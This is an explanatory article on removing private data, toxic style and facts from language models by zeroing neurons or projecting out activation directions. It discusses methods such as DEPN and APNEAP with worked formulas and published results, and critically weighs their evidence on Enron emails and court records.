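# Unlearning by ablation: removing neurons and activation directions from language models

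## Neurons, activation directions and what it means to ablate them

Unlearning by ablation is a family of techniques for removing chosen content from a trained language model. Researchers look for the components tied to that content, such as single neurons or directions in the space of the model's internal vectors, and then switch them off or edit them out of the weights. The content may be a phone number from an old email, a tendency towards abusive language, or a body of facts. "Unlearning" here means any change to a trained model after which it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge or behaviour.

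### Why not simply retrain?

Nobody can check all the text used to train a large model, so unwanted material gets in. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual concerns: attackers can extract memorised personal details, which brings in data-protection law and the "right to be forgotten"; rights holders object to the use of their texts; and some knowledge helps people who mean harm. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) addresses the last concern, using facts useful for bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Toxic language is a different kind of problem because it involves how a model writes rather than any particular fact.

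Deleting the offending documents and retraining costs too much for a large model, especially if removal requests keep arriving, as *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) points out. Filtering the data before training would require labelling the whole corpus, and in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone could do this. Privacy leaks also tend to surface only after training, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *DEPN*, and by then only the model can be changed.

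Unlearning methods work with two bodies of data. The forget set holds the content to remove, and the retain set holds the data on which behaviour should stay the same. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a strict relation between the two. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set and R for D without F. Training involves chance, so one compares distributions of models, and a procedure counts as (approximate) unlearning if

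distance(models after unlearning F, models trained from scratch on R) ≤ τ

for some small tolerance τ. This is a hard test to run on a large language model, because it calls for the very retraining that unlearning was supposed to spare. Qiu and colleagues therefore settle for a working goal: the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should keep everything else. Even the retain set is often out of reach. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) replaces it with texts close in subject to the forget set plus general text from Wikipedia.

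The strict and loose definitions differ in substance. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised solutions to mathematics problems. After "unlearning", it may fail to reproduce the solutions but keep the skill it gained from them. Under the strict definition, the skill should go too, unless a model trained without the solutions would also have it. Under the loose definition, somebody has to decide what counts as the content to be removed. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it may still produce the sentence "The Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France".

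To find out whether an edit has damaged a model, researchers commonly measure perplexity, which expresses how badly the model predicts a text. Take the probability that the model gave to each actual token (a word or piece of a word), average the logarithms, flip the sign and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ )

A perplexity of 3 means roughly that the model was as unsure as if it had to pick among three equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better on ordinary text, but Wu and colleagues count a rise in perplexity on a private sentence as a success, because the model is meant to forget that sentence.

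### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, in which what one layer adds stays available to all later layers until one of them cancels it. Removing a component's contribution means leaving one term out of this sum.

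The MLP layer consists of an input matrix, a nonlinearity and an output matrix. Its hidden units are the neurons. Each neuron i has a vector kᵢ in the input matrix, and the layer takes the dot product of kᵢ with the incoming vector x and passes it through the nonlinearity f, for instance ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, aᵢ = f(x·kᵢ), and it varies from token to token. Each neuron also has a vector vᵢ in the output matrix. The output of the layer is

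y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b

where b is a constant, the bias. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In BERT-base, the 2018 model on which Wu and colleagues ran their main tests, the figures are 3,072 and 768, in each of 12 layers. Many current models compute the activation in a slightly different way, multiplying two dot products together after passing one of them through the nonlinearity, but Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the same sum describes them as well.

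In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted this sum in a way that much of the work on ablation relies on. They call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. The key detects a pattern in the preceding text, and the value adds content to the stream in proportion to how well the pattern matched. To test this for keys, they sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 13 responded to passages ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 to passages about television shows. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as a particular last word, while those in upper layers more often responded to topics.

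The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked how often the top-ranked token matched the token following the passage that most strongly activated the key. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, and in higher layers the rate rose to about 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but for most neurons the test found no match between the pattern that activates them and the word they promote. Neurons also rarely act alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single neuron in it, which is a reason for caution about locating a fact in one neuron.

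### Two ways to ablate, in numbers

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, and the component can be a neuron or a direction. Take a layer with two neurons, no bias, and vectors of only two coordinates. The output vectors are v₁ = (1,0) and v₂ = (1,1), and on some token the activations are 2 and 3. The output is

2·(1,0) + 3·(1,1) = (5,3)

Suppose the second coordinate carries the unwanted content. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves 2·(1,0) = (2,0). This removes the unwanted 3, but also three of the five harmless units in the first coordinate. A milder option is damping, which multiplies the neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of one half gives (3.5, 1.5), which retains half of the unwanted content.

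The alternative is to project out a direction. For a direction u of length 1, projection subtracts from a vector whatever part of it lies along u:

y′ = y − (u·y)u = (I − P)y, with P = uuᵀ

With u = (0,1), this turns (5,3) into (5,0), removing the unwanted second coordinate and leaving the first unchanged. To remove a whole subspace, meaning all combinations of a few directions, we pick perpendicular directions that span it and add their matrices uuᵀ to get P. The example makes projection look easier than it is, because it assumes we already know exactly which direction to remove.

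Both edits can be made permanently in the weights, because the output matrix consists of the vectors vᵢ. Replacing a neuron's output vector with zeros zeroes the neuron, and applying I − P to every output vector in the layer projects out the direction.

| Edit | v₁ | v₂ | Output for activations 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1,0) | (1,1) | (5,3) |
| Zero the second neuron | (1,0) | (0,0) | (2,0) |
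| Project out (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) | (5,0) |

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) use the projection form in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*. They make the edit once, and the edited model replaces the old one with the same architecture. This kind of projection affects only what the edited layer adds to the residual stream. If an attention layer or another MLP layer also adds a component along (0,1), that component remains. A bias needs the same treatment as the output vectors.

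### Features as directions

Projection makes sense only if concepts correspond to directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which every feature of the input, such as being about dogs or being rude, has its own direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features present, each scaled by that feature's strength. The best-known illustration comes from older word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

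*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and numbers for addition along a spiral. The weak form has plenty of support, including for sentiment and toxicity, but each finding holds only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. The survey also reports that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear representation for relations whose two halves often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Private details are usually rarer still, so methods that work on directions may be better at removing toxicity than at removing phone numbers.

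*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) points out that the hypothesis combines two claims, that a feature adds a certain direction to the vector and that a dot product with some probe vector can recover the feature's strength. The direction and the probe can differ, so a probe that detects unwanted content perfectly may still be the wrong direction to remove. In the worked example, suppose v₁ = (1,0) and v₂ = (1,1) are the directions of two features, present with strengths 2 and 3. The probe (0,1) recovers the strength of the second feature, since (0,1)·(5,3) = 3, and the probe (1,−1) recovers that of the first, since 5 − 3 = 2. Projecting out (0,1) leaves (5,0). The probes then give 0 for the second feature, as intended, but 5 instead of 2 for the first, because part of the second feature remains in the vector and is counted as the first.

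### Superposition

One difficulty with neurons is that a network can store more features than it has neurons or dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the networks represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another because their directions are not all perpendicular, but the interference stays low while few features are active at once.

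A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k out of m features are active at a time, and linear probes must be able to read them, then on the order of k² log m neurons are enough, and the number cannot be much smaller. For fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

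The nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which favours features that line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no such bias, since one could rotate all its axes and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes, so a single coordinate there has no particular meaning. Even in an MLP layer, though, features cannot all line up with single neurons if there are more features than neurons. One neuron then takes part in several features, and zeroing it damages all of them. Each feature also spreads over several neurons, so zeroing one neuron removes only part of the feature. Sondej and Yang met this problem in a related setting, when filtering irrelevant content out of the activations and gradients from which they compute weight changes. Dropping single elements was too coarse, which they attributed to superposition, and projecting out directions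 worked much better.

Ye and colleagues offer some evidence in favour of neurons. They compared plain MLP neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary and that researchers built largely to undo superposition. One test measured how well a simple classifier could predict properties such as sentiment. Neurons from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.876 and autoencoder features 0.879, but this near tie is weak evidence because a network with random weights scored 0.837. Human raters did find recognisable concepts almost as easily among the neurons as among the autoencoder features, but a neuron with a clear label may still take part in other features when its activation is weak.

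### What DEPN, ProFS and LAW have in common

Sondej and Yang group DEPN, ProFS and LAW together as methods that try to locate harmful neurons or activation directions and then ablate them. DEPN, by Wu and colleagues, removes private information such as names and phone numbers. It scores each MLP neuron by its contribution to the probability of the private text and sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero. ProFS, by Uppaal and colleagues and first published as DeTox, removes a toxic style of speech. It compares a model's internal vectors for toxic and harmless sentences, extracts the main directions of difference and projects them out of the MLP output matrices. LAW, by Wang and colleagues, removes thousands of facts, such as where a given person lives. It looks for a change to the MLP output matrices that disturbs the output for those facts as much as possible while capping the disturbance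 to everything else. LAW therefore rewrites weights and does not ablate in the strict sense.

The procedure is much the same in each case. Researchers choose examples that bring out the unwanted content, sometimes with harmless counterparts for contrast. They score the components, or pick out the layers that matter, then remove or edit them. Finally, they measure both the unwanted content and the model's other abilities, because a model can stop producing the content simply because it has been damaged. Success with one kind of content is poor evidence of success with another, because a string of digits, a tone of voice and a fact about the world may be represented in a network in different ways. All three methods date from 2023 and 2024, and their results come from models far behind today's.

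Ablation can work only if the content is concentrated in a small number of neurons or directions. Wu and colleagues "speculate" that this is true of private data, and Uppaal and colleagues assume that toxicity occupies a low-dimensional subspace. Geva and colleagues saw hundreds of neurons active in each layer on a typical input, so the assumption is not obviously true.

All three methods also assume that those places are mostly in the MLP layers, and none of them edits attention. MLP layers do hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, but the methods' agreement adds little support because all three base this assumption on the same earlier work, mainly the key-value interpretation of MLP layers and the fact-editing experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Later researchers have directly tested whether such searches find where knowledge is stored.

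Finally, the content to be removed must be separable from the rest. Uppaal and colleagues write an internal vector as the sum of a part for frequent words, a toxic part and a part for context, and remove only the toxic part. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that factual knowledge and reasoning can be separated, although they also report that changes to MLP weights affect reasoning tasks. Closely related facts look hard to separate. Sondej and Yang computed the weight change that would make a model forget that the capital of France is Paris and compared it with the change for the capital of Spain. By their measure of similarity, unlearning Paris disrupts Madrid 84% as strongly. An edit aimed at one of these facts easily alters what the two sentences share, namely the meaning of "capital" and the expectation that a city name comes next.

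## Zeroing the neurons that reproduce private data

DEPN is the most literal form of ablation among the three methods, and its way of scoring neurons comes from earlier work on facts.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT-base, a model trained to fill in blanks. For example, they measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin" in "The capital of Ireland is ___" by raising the neuron's activation step by step from 0 to its normal value and adding up the effects on the probability. Because a single prompt also turns up neurons that respond to its wording or grammar, they repeated the search with an average of about nine paraphrases of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of them.

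About four neurons per fact remained. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose the neurons with the highest activations, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The score therefore identifies neurons that affect the answer, but zeroing them weakens the fact without removing it. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

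The paper also contains a small forerunner of DEPN. For each of four relations that often involve personal information, such as place of birth and place of work, Dai and colleagues picked the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts and set their output vectors to zero. Perplexity on places of birth rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on all other relations rose only from 120.3 to 121.6. The edit for places of work affected other relations more, raising their perplexity by 10%, while perplexity on places of work rose from 58 to 140. All the answers in these tests were single words.

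### How DEPN scores a neuron

Names and phone numbers usually take several tokens, and Wu and colleagues designed DEPN to handle them. They start from a private sequence Y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, and its context X. For example, X might be "___ is a senior writer at ESPN.com" and Y the name that belongs in the blank. The probability that the model leaks Y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

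P(Y|X) = P(y₁|X) · P(y₂|X) · … · P(yₙ|X)

Now take one neuron, whose normal activation on this input is β, and write P(a) for the probability of the whole private sequence when we hold that neuron at the value a. The neuron's attribution score is

score = (β/m) · [ P′(β/m) + P′(2β/m) + … + P′(β) ], with m = 20

P′ is the slope of P, or how fast the probability changes as the activation changes. The method raises the neuron's activation from 0 to its normal value in 20 equal steps, measures the slope at each step, and multiplies the sum of the slopes by the step size.

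Suppose that P(a) = 0.1 + 0.2a and that the neuron's normal value is 2. The slope is 0.2 at every step, so the 20 slopes add up to 4, and the score is (2/20) · 4 = 0.4. Zeroing the neuron lowers the probability by the same amount, from P(2) = 0.5 to P(0) = 0.1. The two figures agree because adding up slopes over small steps approximates an integral, and the integral of the slope from 0 to β is P(β) − P(0). When P is a curve, the 20 steps give this difference only approximately. The intermediate steps are needed because the slope at the normal value alone can mislead. If the model already assigns a phone number a probability near 1, a small change in activation barely changes that probability, even though removing the neuron might change it a lot.

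Wu and colleagues give several formulas for the score that do not quite agree. The integral version multiplies by β although the integral already runs up to β, which would make the score in the example 0.8. The extra factor matters because it favours neurons with large activations. Dai and colleagues avoid it by integrating from 0 to 1. Another of Wu and colleagues' formulas divides each token's slope by that token's probability, which turns the score into the loss of log-probability. In the example this is ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 ≈ 1.61, or 1.53 when computed in 20 steps. Using logarithms makes little difference to the ranking, because P(β) is the probability in the unedited model and so is the same for every neuron. If computed exactly, both scores rank neurons by how far the probability falls when we zero them.

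A weakness of any such score is that it measures the effect of one neuron at a time, whereas DEPN removes hundreds together. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a phone number, zeroing only one has no effect, so both score close to zero and the method doesn't select them.

### Voting and zeroing

A developer will normally want to remove many private strings at once. DEPN computes the scores separately for each private sentence in a batch, then counts how many sentences each neuron scores among the highest on. It sets the z neurons with the highest counts to zero on every input, including those without private data. The developer has to tune z.

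Dai and colleagues also selected neurons that several prompts had in common, but their prompts were paraphrases of one fact. DEPN counts how often each neuron is selected across different private strings. This favours neurons that many phone numbers share, which may have more to do with writing phone numbers in general than with any particular number.

### The test on Enron emails

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the Enron emails, over 500,000 messages that became public during an investigation of the company. They selected 20 phone numbers and 20 names that the model had memorised, along with 100 randomly chosen texts. For the phone numbers, they zeroed 200 of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons, about half a percent.

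They measured the leakage of phone numbers by exposure, a metric from *The Secret Sharer* (2018). Take all the strings that the secret could have been and rank them by the probability that the model gives them. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

If the true number ranks first among all ten billion ten-digit numbers, its exposure is log₂(10¹⁰) ≈ 33.2. Each doubling of the rank lowers exposure by 1. A number absent from the training data should have a random rank, so its exposure averages about 1.4.

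The last column of the results below shows a model trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence.

| Measure | Never trained on the emails | Fine-tuned | After DEPN | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers: exposure (lower is more private) | 1.58 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.12 |
| Names: reciprocal rank (lower is more private) | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
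| Random texts: perplexity (higher is more private) | 10.05 | 2.30 | 3.67 | 8.82 |
| Other emails: perplexity (lower is better) | 25.23 | 3.07 | 3.11 | 5.43 |

DEPN does little damage to the model. It barely changes perplexity on other emails, while differential privacy raises it to 5.43. DEPN also takes less than 5% of the time needed for fine-tuning.

The privacy gain is harder to interpret. A fall in exposure from 15.74 to 9.78 means that the typical number's rank worsens by a factor of 2^5.96, or about 62. If there are ten billion candidates, it drops from around 183,000th place to around 11 millionth. Neither is close to first place, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that even a secret in first place may not appear when the model generates its most likely tokens. Exposure is useful for detecting faint memorisation, but it does not measure how many secrets the model leaks.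 By this measure, DEPN reduces memorisation without eliminating it, as exposure falls 42% of the way to its level in the model that never saw the emails.

For names, the edit covers only 18% of that distance. The measure used, mean reciprocal rank, divides 1 by the rank the model gives each token of the name and averages the results. No rank is better than 1, so the average cannot exceed 1, yet the table has values of 1.21 and 1.15. The published formula therefore cannot have produced these numbers, although names hardly changed whatever the scale.

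DEPN did better on larger models. In a 24-layer BERT, zeroing 400 neurons cut exposure from 18.10 to 7.63, a 58% reduction, compared with 38% in BERT-base and 34% in a four-layer version. It also worked better on numbers that occurred ten or more times in the emails. Wu and colleagues conclude that the more deeply a model memorises private data, the more the responsible neurons cluster. They found most of these neurons in the top three layers of BERT-base, and the share in the upper layers grew from about 40% to 80% over the first six passes through the training data. But these models are all tiny by current standards, and BERT fills in blanks instead of writing text from left to right.

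### Random neurons, other prompts and larger batches

Three further experiments by Wu and colleagues weaken the case that DEPN finds where private data sits. In one of them they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen at random:

| Neurons set to zero | Exposure before | Exposure after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by DEPN | 15.54 | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| Chosen by the method of Dai and colleagues | 15.54 | 10.75 | 3.10 |
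| Chosen at random | 15.54 | 12.48 | 3.07 |

Zeroing random neurons achieves 53% of DEPN's reduction in exposure, with no measurable harm to the model. This may be partly because the researchers selected phone numbers with exposure above 15, which they treated as memorised, and strings picked for an extreme value tend to become less extreme after any disturbance. DEPN still reduces exposure by 2.7 points more than random selection does, a factor of 6.5 in rank, so its scores are informative. But the full drop from 15.74 to 9.78 overstates the contribution of the search for privacy neurons. A stricter control would draw the random neurons from the same upper layers where DEPN finds its own.

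The second experiment varied the prompt. In training, the phone numbers had all followed the words "Contact me at". With that prompt, the edit reduced exposure from 12.52 to 9.77, and adding a colon made little difference. With "Call me at" exposure fell only from 12.31 to 11.82, and with "My phone number is" from 13.41 to 12.96. The numbers were therefore about as exposed under these other prompts after the edit as they had been under the original prompt before it. Wu and colleagues count this as robustness because exposure fell for every prompt, but most of the protection disappears when the wording changes. The edit seems to weaken the link between one phrase and the numbers more than the model's memory of the numbers.

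DEPN also becomes less effective as the amount of private data grows. With 100 phone numbers and 500 zeroed neurons, exposure fell from 12.46 to 10.47. With 1,000 numbers and 2,000 zeroed neurons, over 5% of the total, exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity rose from 3.07 to 3.81. The larger batch had less exposure to remove, but its final score was still far above the 1.58 of a model that never saw the data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the method for small numbers of leaks.

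### Learning which neurons to switch off

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, searched over all neurons together instead of scoring each one separately. They froze the model's weights and multiplied each neuron's activation by a trainable number, called a mask. They trained the masks to make the private tokens less likely, keep ordinary text as likely as before, and switch off as few neurons as possible.

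Gradient descent can't train a mask that is strictly 0 or 1, so Chen and colleagues draw a random value between 0 and 1 from a distribution with an adjustable centre. They stretch it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Most masks end up at exactly 0 or 1, but training can still shift them gradually. Because all the masks act at once, this search can find pairs of neurons that compensate for each other, which scoring neurons one at a time misses.

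They tested the method on GPT-Neo, a family of models that write text from left to right, using Enron emails and records of the European Court of Human Rights. They mainly measured how often the model's top prediction for a private token was correct, given the true text before it.

| Model and data | Private tokens guessed, before → after | Other tokens guessed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters, Enron | 45.8% → 5.6% | 55.6% → 52.4% |
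| 1.3B parameters, Enron | 52.2% → 17.7% | 67.1% → 63.2% |
| 125M parameters, court records | 31.9% → 18.1% | 59.1% → 50.2% |
| 1.3B parameters, court records | 63.3% → 20.0% | 80.0% → 74.7% |

These reductions are large and easier to interpret than exposure, but they come with a greater loss of the model's general ability. On the court records, the model stopped guessing private tokens only after losing about 3.5% of its neurons, but its accuracy on other text began to fall after it lost 2%. This suggests that some of the neurons that private data depends on also serve other purposes, as we would expect from superposition.

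Chen and colleagues found privacy neurons in almost equal proportions in every layer, whereas DEPN found them near the top. The two studies used different models and search methods, so the disagreement does not show that either is wrong, but it makes it risky to treat the neurons that one method selects as a map of where private data is stored. The learned masks also overlapped heavily for data of the same category, such as two separate sets of dates, and less between categories. This fits the suspicion that such methods pick out what a category of private data has in common. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) similarly uses gradient attribution to separate neurons that score highly in all the languages studied from those that score highly in only one.

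### The privacy seesaw

If privacy neurons serve many private strings at once, switching them off for some strings may affect others. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024), including part of the team behind DEPN, tested this in GPT-2 in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned the model on the Enron emails and measured the exposure of all 27,450 phone number instances in them. Only 93 had an exposure above 15, their threshold for memorised data. They assumed that a developer would notice just the 22 most exposed and applied DEPN to those.

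| Phone numbers | Count | Average exposure | Fell | Rose | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted by the edit | 22 | 22.36 → 12.47 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Memorised | 93 | 16.13 → 11.85 | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Not memorised | 27,357 | 8.62 → 8.28 | 22,901 | 977 | 3,479 |

The edit protected the targeted numbers, but 977 others became more exposed, an effect the researchers call the privacy seesaw. Applying DEPN to all 93 memorised numbers only reduced that count to 842. Zeroing more neurons also helped. When over 2,500 were zeroed, none of the 93 memorised numbers became more exposed, but perplexity on other emails rose from 8.83 to 16.74. Very light edits did worst. Zeroing just over ten neurons made 36 of the 93 numbers more exposed and only 25 less exposed.

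It is less certain how much harm the seesaw does. The 977 numbers are 3.6% of those that the model had not memorised, and the count includes rises of any size, such as an exposure going from 8 to 9, which leaves a number far from leaking. Since exposure depends on rank, almost any change to a model will probably raise the exposure of some numbers. A comparison with zeroing random neurons would show how much of the effect is due to DEPN. The finding still means that a developer cannot judge such an edit by the targeted strings alone.

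As a remedy, Wu and colleagues proposed APNEAP, short for Augmented Privacy Neuron Editing via Activation Patching. It changes DEPN in two ways. First, GPT-4 writes imitations of the known private texts, so that the search for neurons covers more kinds of private data. The method then keeps a neuron if its score exceeds 10% of the highest score on at least half of these texts. Second, APNEAP shifts the selected neurons instead of zeroing them. It runs each private sentence through the model together with a harmless copy, in which the number becomes something like "000-0000-000", and records the neurons' activations h on both. The average difference gives a steering vector, which is added whenever the model runs:

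new h = h + α · average(h on private text − h on harmless text), with α = 10

As printed, this formula pushes the activations further towards the private text, so presumably the subtraction should run the other way.

On the 93 memorised phone numbers, APNEAP lowered exposure from 16.13 to 9.23, compared with 11.85 for DEPN, and perplexity rose only from 8.83 to 8.92. A model retrained without the private data had an exposure of 3.44. Retraining protected privacy better than APNEAP on all three datasets, although Wu and colleagues describe APNEAP as comparable to retraining or better. For email addresses, for instance, the reciprocal-rank measure (now on a scale up to 100) fell from 88.47 to 71.55 with APNEAP and to 39.47 with retraining. APNEAP was much faster, taking 0.7 hours for the phone numbers, against 68 hours for retraining.

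Nearly all of the improvement over DEPN comes from shifting the neurons. The synthetic texts alone lowered exposure only from 11.85 to 11.72. Shifting also makes it possible to edit many more neurons. Shifting over 2,500 neurons lowered exposure to 2.71 at a perplexity of 10.20, whereas zeroing that many left exposure at 8.18 and raised perplexity to 16.74. This suggests that much of the damage from ablation comes from removing a neuron's entire activation, including the part unrelated to private data.

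It is less clear that APNEAP prevents the seesaw. With both changes in place, none of the 93 memorised numbers became more exposed, but this result does not cover the 27,357 others, where nearly all the rises had occurred. It is also unclear whether the steering vector's direction matters. *SEA privacy* (2025), a report on a Yale class project, compared the vector with random noise on GPT-Neo-1.3B. The noise reduced the reciprocal-rank measure by about as much (42.9%, versus 43.2% for the vector) and exposure by more (43.6% versus 30.6%). A class project is weak evidence, but if noise works as well, the benefit comes from disturbing these neurons rather than moving them in a particular direction, and the sign in the formula may hardly matter.

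### Cutting connections between attention heads

The methods described so far all act on neurons. *PATCH* (Hughes, Duddu and colleagues, 2025) instead edits circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. The components here are attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

PATCH starts with pairs of sentences that differ in one private detail, such as "arrested in Berlin" and "arrested in New York". It scores each connection in the model by how strongly the connection responds to changing that detail and how much it helps the model predict the right one. It selects the top 5% or 1% of connections for each of three types of information (names, locations and race), keeps only those that appear in all three sets, and replaces the values they carry with zero or an average.

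The test is closer to a real attack than exposure is. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six models on the European court records, among them Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and generated 10,000 texts from each, starting from an empty prompt. They measured recall, the share of private information in the training data that appeared in these texts, excluding anything the model had already produced before fine-tuning. In the medium-sized GPT-2, recall fell from 8.5% to 1.2%, while perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. In the large GPT-2, recall fell from about 11% to 1.8%.

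APNEAP did poorly in the same comparison. It kept perplexity within 1 point of the original, but recall fell by only about 1–3%. This result calls for some caution because the designers of a rival method ran the test, using different data and a different attack from those in the APNEAP paper. Still, a method can evidently reduce exposure without greatly reducing the amount of private text a model outputs.

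Low recall can overstate how well a model protects private data. When Hughes and colleagues combined PATCH with differential privacy in the large GPT-2, recall dropped to about 1%, but around 80% of the private details the model still produced were now genuine, so an attacker could trust them more.

Hughes and colleagues also offer an explanation for the seesaw. The circuits for different types of information mostly use the same attention heads but connect them differently. For names and locations in the small GPT-2, the overlap was 79% for heads and 39% for connections. Removing a whole component to protect one type could therefore disturb the others. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence concerns attention heads, while DEPN edits MLP neurons. The seesaw also appeared among phone numbers, which are all one type of information.

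### Rewriting neurons instead of zeroing them

Some edits of MLP layers avoid DEPN's trouble with large batches. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with text that had preceded email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses in its training data. They then changed the MLP output matrices so that the same prompts led to a dummy such as "mail@domain.com". Successful extractions fell from 2,655 to 5, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.88 to 10.89. The team also checked whether the edit had exposed other private data in the model's output, and found no genuine private data that the original model had not already leaked.

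Their method spreads the change over all layers, in proportion to how much each contributes to the output, instead of looking for a few responsible neurons. This is partly because earlier tests had suggested that localisation does not help to decide where to edit. The method requires the original training text around each private string, which the model's owner has but outsiders usually lack.

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), Hakimi, Lei and colleagues compared zeroing and rewriting on the same neurons. They collected 634 passages that OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, could continue almost word for word, and located a few MLP neurons for each. After editing the neurons, they generated 21 continuations per passage in various ways and counted the passage as recoverable if any continuation came close to the original.

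| Edit, with about five neuron changes per passage | Passages still recoverable |
|---|---|
| Located neurons set to zero | 72% |
| Output vectors of located neurons rewritten | 24% |
| Output vectors of random neurons rewritten | 100% |

Unlike in the DEPN experiment, changing random neurons made no difference here, although this experiment changed far fewer of them, five out of some 350,000 rather than 200 out of 36,864. The search had evidently found neurons that matter, yet zeroing them left most passages intact. Hakimi and colleagues argue that zeroing removes too much because of superposition. Zeroing is also limited because it can only remove a neuron's support for the next word of the passage, whereas a rewritten output vector can push against that word.

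Rewriting also disrupted 19% of the other contexts in which the model had correctly predicted the same words. When Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 such edits in a row, perplexity rose by 1.5 to 108 points, depending on the order of the edits. They don't claim that the underlying information is gone. Like the other researchers discussed here, they tested their edits by checking the model's outputs, which doesn't show whether brief retraining would bring the passages back.

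## Choosing neurons by how they respond to a topic

Gradient attribution, the basis of DEPN, scores a neuron by its effect on a particular output. Researchers can also find neurons without gradients, by running the model on text with and without the unwanted content and picking the neurons that are more active when the content is present. This method suits broad targets such as toxic language or programming, where nobody can list every string the model should stop producing.

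### Scoring a neuron as a toxicity detector

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) treated every neuron as a small toxicity classifier. They took 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a collection of Wikipedia comments and recorded each neuron's highest value in each sentence. A neuron whose high values occur mostly in toxic sentences is a good classifier, or an "expert".

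They measured this by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each point on a neuron's curve corresponds to a threshold, and sentences with values above that threshold are labeled toxic. The curve plots the share of toxic sentences caught against the share of harmless sentences wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a random toxic sentence gets a higher value than a random harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. If a neuron reaches 5 and 3 on two toxic sentences and 4 and 1 on two harmless ones, the toxic sentence has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

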